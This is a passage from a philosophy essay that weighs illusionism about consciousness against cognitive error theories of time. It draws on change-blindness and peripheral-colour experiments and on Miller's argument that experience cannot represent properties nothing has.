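In his 2016 reply to critics, Frankish also left room for an illusion that is more like a perception than a judgement. He suggested that we may have "neuro-senses", which detect aspects of our own brain activity much as other bodily senses detect the position of our limbs. These might represent what they detect as phenomenal.

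If a neuro-sense detects a real brain state and misrepresents it, illusionists would have a closer parallel with ordinary illusions. The brain state exists, as the Müller-Lyer lines do, and only the phenomenal property is missing. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) suggest that "hallucinationism" might be a more accurate name for Frankish's view, since in a hallucination there is no object to perceive, but "illusion" seems the better word if there is such a neuro-sense.

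A representation of this kind could also exist when the person isn't making any judgement about her experience. Frankish raises this possibility in his reply to Blackmore, who thinks the stream of consciousness is a delusion. If the illusion is a judgement we make when we actively introspect, it comes and goes. But the brain might constantly produce simplified representations of its own activity and use them for other purposes, as in Graziano's theory, where a model of attention helps the brain control its attention.

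The difference between an illusion and a false belief matters for infants. Maung argues that a newborn baby can be conscious although it can't yet judge that it is, so its consciousness can't be a mistaken judgement. An illusionist could answer that the baby's brain already represents its sensory states in a misleading way, although the baby has no beliefs about them. If she thinks the illusion consists only in judgements, she has to say that the baby isn't under the illusion. She can still say that it sees, feels pain in the functional sense and badly wants the pain to stop, but realists are likely to see this as a good reason to reject her view.

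Humphrey would say the illusionist has gone too far towards realism. He thinks it absurd to suppose you could experience a feel that doesn't exist, because "the phenomenal feel arises with the representation". Frankish thinks Humphrey may only mean that the feel becomes part of the world as we represent it, like an event in a story. If Humphrey means that representing a feel brings a real one into existence, he is a realist. But representing something doesn't usually create it, and a realist would have to explain why feels are an exception.

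### A pattern of reactions

Frankish has since given a more definite answer in *Consciousness is not what it seems*. Critics object that an illusion of felt qualities would itself need felt qualities, and he replies that they are assuming the wrong account of illusions in general.

Frankish's example is an afterimage. If you stare at a patch of deep purplish blue for a minute and then look at a white wall, the wall looks yellow for a while. He says this happens because your visual system has triggered the reactions that a yellow surface normally causes, including associations, emotional responses and a disposition to think that the wall is yellow. You may know that the wall is white, but your visual system is still "screaming 'Yellow there!'" On this account, nothing yellow has to appear on the wall or in your mind.

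He then applies this to consciousness. To be under the illusion that you are directly acquainted with felt qualities is to have the reactions that such acquaintance would produce, including the firm belief that you are acquainted with them. He asks readers to imagine all the effects that an inner display of felt qualities would have, and then to take away the display. The effects that remain are the illusion.

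This account can explain some cases better than judgement alone. Siewert discusses people with blindsight, who can make correct judgements about things in front of them but say they don't see them. He argues that they differ from people with normal sight in more than the detail of their judgements, because someone with very blurry vision may judge in no more detail than they do and yet has a visual experience. Frankish could say that the blurry object still affects her in many ways it wouldn't affect a person with blindsight. For instance, it catches her attention, and she may be annoyed that she can't make it out. A realist will say that she has these reactions because she has a visual experience.

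Frankish's definition conflicts with his 2016 argument that acquaintance could have no psychological effects. If that argument is right, acquaintance with felt qualities wouldn't produce any reactions, and there would be nothing for the illusion to consist in. He can avoid this by defining the illusion in terms of the reactions people *expect* acquaintance to produce, but then his definition relies on their mistaken theory of acquaintance.

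The other problem is that most reactions, such as a racing heart or a feeling of annoyance, can be inappropriate but not false. If a pattern of reactions is an illusion, something in it has to misrepresent how things are. This could be the belief that one is acquainted with felt qualities, or it could be a separate representation, namely the simplified model that Frankish thinks the brain makes of its own reactions.

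Frankish described this model in similar terms in 2022, adding that we have "a sense that each experience has an indefinable but distinctive character". Clark (2022), in *Are Feels Real?*, objected that having such a character is just what people mean by having a felt quality. Frankish replied that experiences don't have these characters and that we only have the sense that they do. His reply is consistent, but it leaves open whether the "sense" is a belief or something that leads to one.

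### Does illusionism collapse into a cognitive error theory?

Someone who thinks that the sense is only a belief could argue as follows:

1. Illusionists say that people misrepresent their experiences as having phenomenal properties.
2. This only means that people believe, or are disposed to believe, that their experiences have them.
3. Cognitive error theorists also say that people have a false belief about their experiences.
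4. So illusionists and cognitive error theorists attribute the same kind of mistake to people.

If this conclusion is right, the two theories still differ in subject, since illusionism is about felt qualities and cognitive error theories are usually about time. But calling one mistake an "illusion" and the other an "error" would distinguish them only by their causes and how hard they are to correct.

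Some illusionists come close to accepting the second premise. Maung quotes Kammerer's suggestion that scientists could define an appearance as a momentary disposition to believe something, one that the person's other beliefs can't affect. Kammerer also distinguishes illusionism from what he calls *theoretical eliminativism*, which he thinks Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty probably held. On that view, phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist and people believe in it because they have a mistaken theory. Illusionists add that it robustly *seems* to exist. But if seeming is just a stubborn disposition to believe, a theoretical eliminativist who added that people can't give up their mistaken theory would be an illusionist too.

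Illusionists have the illusion without the belief, but this doesn't show by itself that the illusion is anything like a perception, because people can feel inclined to believe things they know are false. A gambler may understand that earlier rolls of the dice don't affect the next one and still feel, after a long run without a six, that one is due. We don't usually think he misperceives the dice. Someone who accepts the error theorists' view of time might similarly go on feeling that her experience represents time as passing.

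The second premise is false if introspection produces a separate representation. A state that helps the brain control attention, and is active even when the person isn't thinking about her experience, does more than produce beliefs. It could misrepresent her experience even if she never formed a belief about it. Illusionism would then differ in kind from cognitive error theory, because people's false beliefs would rest on a representation that was already inaccurate.

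This would also make people who believe in phenomenal properties look more reasonable, like someone who trusts her eyes the first time she sees the Müller-Lyer lines. Tartaglia objected that illusionists leave our judgements about experience with causes but no evidence. A separate representation would give us evidence, although misleading evidence. If there is only a disposition to judge, his objection remains.

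Frankish's recent account fits better with a separate representation, because it needs something that keeps misrepresenting our reactions after we stop believing in felt qualities. On Garfield's illusionism, we mistake the properties of objects for properties of our own sensory systems, so the illusion seems much more likely to be just a false belief. But Frankish hasn't shown that the brain contains a model of the right kind. Graziano has proposed a candidate, but even if he is right about how we control attention, his model may not represent experiences as having feels.

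### Error theorists need seemings too

Cognitive error theories fail if there is nothing to seeming except judging. Their proponents blame our beliefs about experience, saying that many people think time seems to them to pass, although it doesn't really seem that way. But if Dennett is right that there is no difference between thinking that something seems so and its really seeming so, then time does seem to pass to anyone who thinks it does.

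Rosenthal's point about Dennett leads to the same result. Error theorists attribute to us an accurate experience of time that many people don't believe they have. Dennett's account, as Rosenthal understands it, leaves no room for an experience someone doesn't believe they have.

Error theorists have to distinguish how experience presents things from what we believe about experience. Hoerl's explanation using the hands of a watch, for example, requires that we really perceive the second hand's movement and also have a false belief about that perception. But error theorists don't need to say that such perceptions have felt qualities. They could accept Frankish's functional definition of experience, as long as a sensory state can represent one tick of a clock following another while the hearer believes that the state represents something more.

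## The apparent detail of vision as a test case

Vision is easier to study than the experience of time passing, because an experimenter can't stop time but can change part of what someone is looking at and then ask her about it. People tend to say that when they look at a street, they see the whole scene at once, in detail and in colour. But many psychologists think that people see fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail held at arm's length, as Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* explains. If the psychologists are right, people may be wrong about their own visual experience.

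Philosophers call this supposed mistake the *grand illusion*. *Is the Visual World a Grand Illusion?* (2002) discusses a kind of sceptic who doubts whether we even have the perceptual experience we think we have. The name leaves open what kind of mistake this would be. If vision presents very little detail but people believe it presents a lot, their error is cognitive, and their experience may be accurate about the little it does present.

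### Missing a change

In the 1990s, psychologists at Cornell University tested 15 pedestrians who didn't know they were in an experiment. A man with a map asked each pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them, and one of the carriers secretly changed places with the man. The replacement wore different clothes, had a clearly different voice, and differed in height by about five centimetres. Only 7 of the 15 said they had noticed the change.

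All seven were students of roughly the same age as the two men. The psychologists then dressed the men as construction workers and tried again with 12 students. Only 4 reported the change when asked if they had seen anything unusual. One student who missed it said that she had just seen a construction worker and hadn't taken in what he looked like as an individual.

Psychologists use the term *change blindness* for the failure to notice changes in a scene, even large ones. A sudden change normally produces a flicker of movement that attracts attention. If a door, a blank screen or an eye movement hides the flicker, people often miss the change.

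The pedestrians who missed the switch could still have seen the first man in great detail. Noticing the switch required them to see him, remember what he looked like and compare him with the second man, and they could have failed at either of the last two steps.

### Expecting to notice

People are also bad at predicting what they will miss. Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007), in *Change blindness blindness*, describe an earlier study in which people expected to be 83 per cent accurate at detecting changes that only 11 per cent of viewers had noticed.

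Beck and colleagues wanted to know whether people understand how much looking for a change helps them notice it. They asked 102 students to search a photograph of a room or a table for a pair of glasses that wasn't there. When a student finished searching, the screen went blank for a fifth of a second, and the photograph came back with one object replaced by another. Only 39 students (38 per cent) could say what had changed. The success rate was 65 per cent when the scene had four objects and 9 per cent when it had ten.

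Other students saw the same kinds of changes with arrows pointing to them, and said whether they would have noticed each one if they hadn't been expecting it. Twenty of the 24 thought they would have noticed most of the changes. But people were not overconfident about how well students would do when they knew that something would change. Those students detected 78 per cent of the changes, while a separate group predicted 71 per cent.

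So people seem to overestimate how much they notice when they aren't looking for it. A false belief about this ability is different from a false belief about experience. In the earlier study, people remained overconfident even when more than an hour separated the original scene from the changed one. They can't have thought they would still be seeing the original scene an hour later, so at least some of their overconfidence must have been about memory.

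People sometimes underestimate how many others will notice a change. Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, used a card trick in which a magician secretly swaps all the cards. Sixty students, who knew about the swap, estimated how many people out of ten would notice it. When the change was subtle, with only the suits changing, they guessed about four, and 22.5 per cent of a second group noticed. When it was obvious, with a mixture of red and black cards becoming all red, they guessed about five, but 72.5 per cent noticed. This makes it harder to explain people's predictions by a general belief that they see everything in front of them.

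### Taking the colour away

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested something closer to what people say about their experience. They put 160 people in eye-tracking virtual reality headsets showing real scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a street dance, and told them to look around naturally.

Each person explored four normal scenes for 20 seconds each. The fifth scene was in full colour for seven seconds. Then, over five seconds, the colour faded from everything except a circle around the point where the person was looking. The circle moved with her eyes, and everything outside it stayed grey for the final eight seconds.

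The experimenters used circles of four sizes and tested 40 people with each size. Afterwards they asked vague questions first ("Did you notice anything strange...?") and finally asked about the colours.

| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

One group saw colour only inside a circle with a radius of 10°, which is about 20 centimetres across at arm's length and covers less than 5 per cent of the visual field. Nearly a third of the people in that group did not notice that everything else had turned grey. When the experimenters showed people what had happened, all of them could see the grey and were astonished that they had missed it.

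In a second experiment, 20 people who knew about the trick watched for the colour to disappear. On average, they couldn't reliably detect the grey when it began more than about 37.5° from where they were looking. So attention makes a big difference, but even people who are paying attention miss some of the colour loss.

People often take these results to mean that we are nearly colour-blind outside the centre of our vision. The psychologist Nick Chater says so in *Consciousness Explored*, because the eye has few colour-sensitive cells there. Cohen and colleagues disagree. They point out that the outer retina still has about 4,000 of these cells per square millimetre, and that people see colours there nearly as well as in the centre if the coloured objects are large enough. Also, 70 per cent of people noticed when only the smallest circle was in colour, so most of them must have been getting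 some information about colour from outside it.

### Four explanations of the same answer

Consider a woman in the headset who says that she noticed nothing odd about the colours. There are at least four explanations of her answer:

- *Sparse experience.* She wasn't experiencing colour at the edge in the first place, so her experience hardly changed when it went grey. If she believes that she saw colour everywhere, she has a false belief about an accurate but limited experience.
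- *Rich experience.* She experienced the colour and then the grey, but she forgot the grey at once or could never use the experience to answer questions.
- *Filling in.* Her brain supplied the missing colour, so she went on experiencing colour at the edge after it had gone. She described her experience correctly, but the experience was an illusion.
- *Available detail.* It seemed to her only that she could see the colour of anything by looking at it. This was true, because the headset restored the colour wherever she looked.

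She would say "no" in each case. Only the first explanation clearly involves a cognitive error, and it does so only if she has the false belief.

Susan Blackmore, whose delusionism also concerns the stream of consciousness, favours the first explanation. In *Delusions of consciousness* (2016), she says that people believe they have a detailed inner picture because they find detail wherever they look. They can't easily check what something looks like when they aren't looking at it, so nothing corrects the belief. Frankish similarly says that we mistake the availability of visual information for its presence. He calls this "a sort of illusion" but thinks it consists in false beliefs and expectations about our own experience, which makes it a cognitive error in the sense used here.

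This explanation is more specific than the one error theorists have for our beliefs about time. It describes a simple way to draw the wrong conclusion from the ordinary experience of always finding detail. But it assumes that people do draw that conclusion.

Supporters of rich experience can appeal to *iconic memory*, a very brief memory of what one has just seen. In a typical experiment, several rows of letters flash up and disappear before a signal indicates which row to report. People can report most of whichever row is indicated, but they can't report all the rows, so they must briefly have had information about more letters than they could list. However, that information might have become conscious only when the signal directed attention to it, so the experiment doesn't show that people consciously experienced every letter in detail.

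As a compromise, Rosenholtz (2020) argues in *Demystifying visual awareness* that peripheral vision keeps much useful information but loses what people need for certain tasks, including many that psychologists use to test visual experience. Some of the other tasks may require too complex a decision. On this view, people could do badly in the tests even if their experience was fairly rich.

One version of this idea is that the edge of vision represents a summary. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* compares it to a compressed file that preserves the gist and discards fine detail. Someone might see a lot of mixed green to her left without seeing the colour of each leaf. She would be right that she sees the whole scene in colour but wrong if she thinks she sees all of it in detail. This view is attractive, but it doesn't easily explain why anyone failed to notice the grey in the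 headset, because removing all the colour changes the gist too.

### Did anyone believe it?

The philosopher Alva Noë thinks the whole debate rests on a bad description of what seeing is like. In *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (2000), written with Luiz Pessoa and Evan Thompson, he grants that the brain may not build a detailed representation of a scene but denies that this prevents us from perceiving the detail. It would do so only if seeing worked by constructing an inner picture of the world, and he thinks vision doesn't work that way.

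In *Précis of Action In Perception*, Noë says that the world shows up for us "in so far as it is available", and he thinks it is a mistake about experience to suppose that the world shows up as it would in a picture. When you look at a plate from an angle, you have a sense of its roundness, although you can't strictly see its roundness from there. He thinks the colour of a car can be present to you in the same way while you attend to something else about the car.

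If Noë is right, we don't believe that all the detail is in view at once, so change blindness doesn't show that we are wrong. Andy Clark (2002) explains in *Is Seeing All It Seems?* that, on this view, the mistake is a technical one in a theory that experience leads some of us to construct. Some philosophers say something similar about the passage of time.

Ordinary behaviour fits this view well. People lean forward to read a menu and turn their heads to see who has come in, and they aren't surprised that they have to. Their lack of surprise would be odd if they really thought they saw the whole scene in equal detail.

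The psychologist Kevin O'Regan explains our impression of detail much as Noë does. *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion* quotes him as saying that if we "so much as faintly ask ourselves some question" about our surroundings, our eyes immediately supply the answer. But O'Regan calls the impression an illusion. He and Noë can agree about how vision works and still disagree about whether there is an error, because they disagree about how things seem to people.

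The obvious objection to Noë is that people find these experiments surprising. He could answer that they are surprised by how little they notice, not by how little they see. This is a good answer for the change blindness results, since Beck and colleagues asked people what they would notice, not how much they could see at once. It works less well for the headset. People were astonished that they had missed the grey, and a natural explanation is that they thought they were seeing colour there. But they may only have assumed that such a large change would catch their attention, and nobody asked them which it was.

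Another difficulty for Noë is that his word "available" covers two cases. The grey areas of the virtual scene had no colour to perceive, although people would have found colour by looking at them. If it seemed to people only that they would find colour wherever they looked, they were right, but if the scene seemed to be coloured already, they were under an illusion. Noë would have to say which case he means.

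### What would separate the explanations

Cohen and colleagues prefer the view that people were unaware of the grey. They think it would be surprising if someone consciously saw nearly all the colour vanish and immediately forgot it, and they cite earlier experiments on computer screens that counted against forgetting. But they admit it "may be logically impossible" to exclude forgetting or lack of access in an experiment like theirs, which relies on what people can report afterwards.

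People can also report noticing a change that they missed. Three of the students who met the construction workers said at first that they had seen nothing unusual, but claimed to have noticed the switch when the psychologists asked about it directly. They couldn't describe any difference between the two men, so they were probably just agreeing with the question.

Researchers can measure behaviour instead of relying on what people say. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search*, published in 2026, cites earlier experiments in which removing colour from the edge of the visual field affected how long people took to find an object and how their eyes moved. This shows that the visual system uses colour from the edge, but not that people experience it, because the brain can use information that never becomes conscious. A supporter of sparse experience can therefore accept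 these results.

Another approach is to change what people expect. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people study virtual scenes. Half of them saw a neighbouring part of the same scene before turning their heads towards a view that was grey except for a central circle, and the others saw a plain grey image first. In the first group, 33 per cent noticed the loss of colour, compared with none in the second. With six people in each group, this is very weak evidence. If each person had one such trial, only two people noticed.

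Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory may support our impression of a richly coloured world. But if memory did this by filling in missing colour, we might expect people who remembered the scene to notice the grey *less* often. Their result fits better with the idea that people remember what colours to expect, which makes it easier to notice when those colours are missing. A larger experiment could test this.

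It would also help to know whether the impression of detail persists in people who believe it is mistaken. Chater firmly believes that conscious vision is sparse, but he says that when he looks up from his laptop he still has the impression of an entire room, with its books, pens and mugs in considerable detail. If this impression were only a false belief, he should have lost it. He may still be inclined to believe that he sees the detail, or his vision may really present the room as detailed. Noë offers a simpler explanation, that the detail is still available to Chater and still seems available.

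Chater thinks our sense of a rich visual world is the sense that any question we ask about it will have a ready answer. He suggests looking for evidence in people with brain damage. People with *simultanagnosia* seem to be aware of only one object at a time and to lose the impression of a rich scene, perhaps because they can't easily move their attention to the rest of it. People with *visual neglect* may ignore everything on one side but often have no sense that anything is missing. Chater suggests that they never ask about that side, so they never find that they can't answer.

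Neglect is awkward for Noë because the detail on the ignored side isn't available to people with neglect, yet the scene doesn't seem incomplete to them. He could reply that they have no impression of that side at all, not even that it is full of detail. To test this, researchers would have to ask them about that side without drawing their attention to it, and the same problem arises with the edge of normal vision.

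The most direct test for a cognitive error would be to ask people, before they take part in any experiment, whether they think they see all the detail of a scene at once or only that they can see any of it by looking. Noë would have good evidence that only theorists are mistaken if most people chose the second answer. If most people said they see all the detail at once, there would still be a dispute about whether their belief was false, because that depends on what they experience and not just on what they say.

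### How much we experience and what experience is

A person can believe that visual experience is as rich as it seems and still be an illusionist about phenomenal consciousness. Frankish says that the grand illusion is about the *extent* of conscious experience, while illusionism is about its *nature*. Someone who thinks that vision is sparse can still believe that the little we experience has real phenomenal properties.

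Frankish nevertheless thinks that change blindness supports illusionism in two ways. First, if people regularly overestimate how detailed and stable their visual experience is, then they can be under a kind of illusion about their own consciousness. This gives illusionism limited support, but even Searle could accept this possibility, because an error about the amount of detail in an experience is much easier to accept than an error about whether the experience has a feel.

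The support also depends on the sparse explanation being correct. If experience is rich, people were right about it but failed to report some of it. If Noë is right, they never had the false belief that is supposed to show how unreliable they are.

Blackmore points out another difference. According to Frankish, introspection represents something complicated as simple. With vision, Blackmore thinks people do the opposite and credit their experience with more than it contains. So even if both errors are real, one explanation is unlikely to account for both.

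Frankish's other reason comes from Dennett, who argues that change blindness undermines familiar intuitions about phenomenal properties. In Frankish's example, a car on a screen changes from red to green and you don't notice. If the felt quality of that part of your experience changed too, he says, you can be wrong about your own phenomenal properties. If it didn't, the felt quality changes only after you notice the new colour, although we were supposed to notice colours *because* of their felt qualities.

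A realist can accept that the quality changed. Failing to notice a change is different from being wrong about how things are now, and someone who missed the switch might still answer correctly if asked what colour the car is. She would be mistaken only if she believed the colour had stayed the same. Frankish's example therefore causes trouble only for realists who think that nothing in our experience can go unnoticed.

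Illusionists may find it harder to claim that experience is rich but unreported. If an experience is just the sum of our reactions to a stimulus, as Frankish now thinks, then a colour at the edge of vision that had no effect on us would not be part of our experience. A colour that guided someone's eyes but never reached her memory or speech would be a borderline case. A realist may insist that she either experienced the colour or didn't, whereas an illusionist can say that once we know all the colour's effects on her, there is nothing more to find out.

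## How a mind could represent a property that nothing has

The people who missed the grey in the virtual reality headset had seen colours all their lives. If they thought the edge of the scene was still coloured, they were attributing a familiar property to the wrong place. Most illusions are like this. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal but aren't, while many other lines are. But non-dynamists think nobody has ever encountered robust passage, and strong illusionists think nobody has ever had an experience with a felt quality. If either view is right, it is much harder to see how a mind could represent the property in question, since it has never encountered it.

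Hoerl raised this difficulty for passage illusionism and called it the *intelligibility problem*. Miller develops it into probably the best argument for preferring cognitive error to illusion in the case of time. She assumes that time does not robustly pass, and argues that experience is then very unlikely to represent it as passing.

### Modest and immodest representations

Perceptual illusions usually arise when a useful capacity gives the wrong result. Miller accepts an explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion on which the visual system treats the angles at the ends of the lines as signs of depth. The system takes one line to be further away than the other and therefore represents that line as longer. The same process helps us judge the sizes of real objects at different distances.

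Miller distinguishes two views of what a capacity to detect some feature F can represent. According to *representational modesty*, it produces representations whose content is no richer than F. According to *representational immodesty*, it sometimes represents F together with another feature, G, which is entirely distinct from F.

A modest capacity can still produce mistakes. People are so good at detecting faces that they sometimes see one in a cloud. There is no face there, but their experience represents nothing beyond a face. The capacity would be immodest if it also led them to represent something else, such as a halo, whenever they saw a face.

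Her main example of immodesty is colour. Vision detects how surfaces reflect light, but Chalmers argues in *Perception and the Fall from Eden* that it also represents an apple as having a simple red quality spread evenly over its skin. This quality seems to belong to the apple itself and not to depend on light or on anyone looking. He calls it "perfect redness". He thinks objects would have perfect colours in an imaginary Garden of Eden, but that nothing in our world has them.

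Miller finds modesty more plausible in general. Capacities to detect faces, food and predators evolved because those things mattered to our ancestors. She also thinks mental states get their content at least partly by *co-varying* with what they represent (being present when it is present and absent when it is absent), and a state can't co-vary with something that never exists.

Modesty therefore creates a problem for passage illusionists. We can see a face in a cloud because we have a capacity to detect faces, which works well when faces are present. If time never robustly passes, we have no capacity to detect robust passage, and so none that could give a false alarm.

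### The argument from modesty

Miller sets out this part of the argument in steps, where F is any feature of time that we can detect:

- A1: When someone uses her capacity to detect F, she has a representation whose content is no richer than F.
- A2: If a phenomenal state accompanies this detection, its content is no richer than the content of that representation.
- A3: A phenomenal state does accompany it.
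- L: So the content of this phenomenal state is no richer than F.
- A4: Any state that represents robust passage has content richer than F.
- C: So this phenomenal state does not represent robust passage.

Suppose F is the order of two sounds. A man hears a door close and then a dog bark, and his experience represents the bark as later. A1 to A3 imply that this experience represents nothing richer than that order. Robust passage involves more than order, so his experience doesn't represent it.

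A1 is the assumption of modesty. Miller thinks A2 is true because the content of a phenomenal state just is what it represents. Miller also thinks illusionists have to accept A3, because without a phenomenal state there would be nothing to suffer from an illusion.

She spends the most time on A4. To represent robust passage, a state must represent some events as objectively present and also represent a change in which events are objectively present. It isn't enough to represent an event as happening *now*, in the sense of happening at the same time as one's perception of it, because everyone agrees that different events are present in that sense at different times.

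Socrates arguably represented H2O whenever he thought about water, although he knew no chemistry, because water is H2O. A passage illusionist might say that we likewise represent objective presentness without realising it. But passage illusionists think that nothing is objectively present, so they can't identify objective presentness with the ordinary "now".

### Why combining modest contents doesn't help

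People can think about things that don't exist. Miller suggests that we represent a flying horse by combining representations of horses and wings, each of which co-varies with something real. We may sometimes combine representations in perception too. In M. C. Escher's print *Relativity*, we seem to see an impossible arrangement of staircases, perhaps because our visual system combines accurate representations of several possible ones.

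So perhaps experience represents robust passage by combining simpler representations. Miller lists capacities that could supply them. We can judge how long something lasts, tell whether two events are simultaneous, tell which came first, see things move and change, and mentally revisit our past. Even capacities that sound similar can be separate. When two flashes are close enough in time, for example, people can tell that they weren't simultaneous but not which came first.

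She grants that perception might combine these contents in any way. But she argues that no combination of order, duration and motion represents an event as objectively present, just as no arrangement of staircases would give us a picture of a horse.

One possible reply is that objective presentness may itself have ingredients. According to the *growing block theory*, the past and present exist but the future doesn't, and to be present is to be at the growing edge of reality. An experience might then represent an event as objectively present by representing that it exists and that nothing later does.

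But not representing any later events is different from representing that there are none. Moving from the first to the second, as in the headless woman trick, seems more like a mistaken inference than a misleading experience. If so, the reply helps the cognitive error theorist more than the passage illusionist.

### Could experience add objective presentness?

Passage illusionists can reject A1 instead, and Miller thinks most of them implicitly do. Paul and Dainton, for example, think we experience moving things as having an extra dynamic quality. Miller's main objection is that experiencing such a quality wouldn't amount to representing a privileged present that changes.

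Miller then asks why we might represent objective presentness, and compares it with colour and weight. An object's weight depends on gravity, but gravity varies so little over the Earth's surface that animals can safely treat weight as belonging to the object alone. They can treat colour the same way, so it would make sense for a perceptual system to represent both as *intrinsic*, meaning that an object has them in itself. She is not convinced that colour experience is immodest, but she can see how it might have become so.

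She can't give a similar explanation of objective presentness, because it is complicated to represent and representing it has no benefit. A mind would have to represent present events as the only ones that exist, while also representing other events that did or will exist but don't. Or it would have to represent all events as existing and only some of them as having a special property of presentness. By contrast, a mind can represent an event as happening now without representing any past or future events.

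The experience that people describe as time passing seems constant, so it probably comes from basic mechanisms that we share with other animals. Many animals keep track of time, and researchers have found that even bumblebees can judge durations. Miller gives the example of a labradoodle named Annie. She would be astonished if Annie didn't have this experience, but she is confident that Annie does not represent objective presentness. She takes this as a reason to think that we don't either.

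We might question both of Miller's judgements about Annie. A passage illusionist could also try to copy the explanation of weight. Whether an event is happening now depends on when one perceives it, but all the animals Annie deals with share practically the same "now". So her perceptual system might treat presentness as belonging to the events themselves, much as it treats weight as belonging to a stick.

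Miller considers a similar reply. Perhaps we represent simultaneity as objective because we never travel very fast relative to one another and so can safely treat it that way. She answers that objective simultaneity isn't objective presentness. In a universe that obeyed Newton's physics, there could be a fact about which events were simultaneous even if no time was objectively the present.

This answer doesn't fully deal with the comparison with weight, on which perception represents presentness itself as intrinsic. Representing presentness this way may not be very complicated either. Someone can see a tomato as red without representing other things as not red, so perhaps she could represent an event as objectively present without representing other events that aren't.

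However, weight differs from one stick to another, whereas everything Annie perceives is present, so a label that applied to all of it would give her no information. She might need to distinguish what she perceives from what she remembers, but an ordinary "now" would be enough for that. Passage illusionists would also have to explain how she represents a change in which events have the label. They still have the harder task, although representing objective presentness may not be as complicated as Miller suggests.

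Even if her argument succeeds, it doesn't establish cognitive error theory on its own. Experience could misrepresent time in some other way, and perhaps only philosophers believe that it represents robust passage.

### Useful mistakes

Modesty is easiest to defend if mental states have to co-vary with what they represent. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that they may not have to. She distinguishes the property a state *tracks*, or co-varies with, from the property it represents. If these differ, the state may get things wrong in the same way every time, which she calls *reliable misrepresentation*.

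She compares this to the SAT, an American test for university applicants. Suppose people who take it twice get about the same score each time, but their scores don't predict how well they will do at university. The test must be tracking something, perhaps how long they prepared or how much their parents earn, but not what it is supposed to measure.

A reliable mistake can also be useful. Suppose nothing is really red, but your car looks red to you whenever you see it. You can still find it in a car park by searching for something that looks red. Evolution could therefore have favoured colour experience even if nothing has the colours we see.

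Mendelovici uses such cases of reliable misrepresentation against *tracking theories*, which hold that states get their content from what they track in certain favourable conditions. In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2013), Artiga defends a tracking theory on which content depends on evolutionary function. He argues that the theory can allow for most of these cases and that ruling out the rest is no objection to it. Mendelovici replies in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* that a good theory can't rule them out.

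If Mendelovici is right, Miller can't support modesty just by saying that content requires co-variation. But this doesn't help passage illusionists much. Seeing your car as red helps you find it because most of the other cars don't look red. If everything you perceived looked objectively present, that wouldn't help you find anything.

Reliable misrepresentation is a more promising idea for illusionists about consciousness than for illusionists about the passage of time. Introspection might represent one visual state as reddish and another as greenish, and these representations could help you tell the two states apart even if neither state has a felt quality.

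### Applying the argument to consciousness

Miller's argument is about time, and she does not apply it to phenomenal consciousness. But strong illusionists face a similar problem. They think introspection detects physical properties of our experiences and represents felt qualities, which nothing has. An argument modelled on hers would run as follows:

1. When introspection detects a physical property of an experience, it produces a representation whose content is no richer than that property.
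2. Any state that represents a felt quality has richer content than this.
3. So introspection does not represent felt qualities when it detects these physical properties.

Her second and third premises are about phenomenal states, so an illusionist can't accept them as they stand. But the new argument works without them, as long as introspection produces representations of some kind, whether or not these have a feel.

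Conservative realists can reject step 2 because they think a felt quality is a physical property of an experience. On their view, introspection could represent the quality just by representing that property, as Socrates may have represented H2O by thinking about water. Strong illusionists can't say this, for the same reason that passage illusionists can't say that representing the ordinary "now" amounts to representing objective presentness. Strong illusionists therefore have to reject step 1 or accept the conclusion.

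Kammerer distinguishes rich illusions from sparse ones, and modest introspection could produce a sparse illusion by leaving out nearly everything about an experience. A modest capacity can also produce a rich illusion, as when we see a face in a cloud, but only because it can detect real faces. If felt qualities don't exist, introspection has no real ones to detect, so it can't produce a rich illusion of them in this way. So if Kammerer is right that the illusion of consciousness is rich, introspection must either be immodest or combine simpler contents into something false.

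Miller's case against immodesty applies less clearly here. Representing objective presentness is difficult, but introspection might represent a felt quality because doing so is easier than representing the truth. Representing a sensory state as having one simple feel, as Frankish suggests, avoids having to represent all its complicated features. The illusionist would still have to explain why introspection represents the state as simple instead of just leaving out the details.

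Annie is also a less decisive example. The claim that she represents her pains as having simple, intrinsic qualities may be as hard to believe as the claim that she represents objective presentness. An illusionist can accept this and say that Annie, like a newborn baby, feels pain without being under the illusion. Illusionists who think the illusion comes from basic mechanisms can't give this answer so easily. Humphrey, for instance, thinks that the illusion gave the creatures that had it a new interest in their own existence, and that only the belief in a soul is specific to humans.

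### What the colour case can explain

Since Miller can see how colour experience might be immodest, an illusionist could try to explain introspection in the same way. The reddish character of an experience might depend on the experience's connections to other brain states. These connections may be so stable that introspection does not need to track them, just as an animal on Earth does not need to track gravity when it judges the weight of a stick. Introspection might therefore represent the character as intrinsic.

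This could explain why felt qualities seem intrinsic, but not why there seem to be felt qualities at all. Miller's explanation of colour has the same limit. It shows how a system that already represents red could come to represent it as belonging to the apple alone. Chalmers thinks that vision represents a particular quality, perfect redness, and we would still need to explain how it does that.

Chalmers argues that we can represent perfect redness even if we have never met anything that has it, because we can represent other properties that nothing has, such as being a round square. One could object that being a round square combines simpler properties, whereas perfect redness is simple. But Chalmers sees no reason to think we must have met examples of a simple property to represent it. On some views inspired by Hume, for instance, we represent events as causing one another although there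 is no causation in the world.

This is a good reason not to rule out that a mind can represent a simple property that nothing has. But Chalmers admits that he hasn't explained how we do it. He suggests that the ability to represent perfect colours is rooted in phenomenology itself, and perhaps that having a visual experience is just having perfect colours presented to one. A strong illusionist can't use this suggestion, because she would be explaining the illusion of felt qualities by appealing to real ones.

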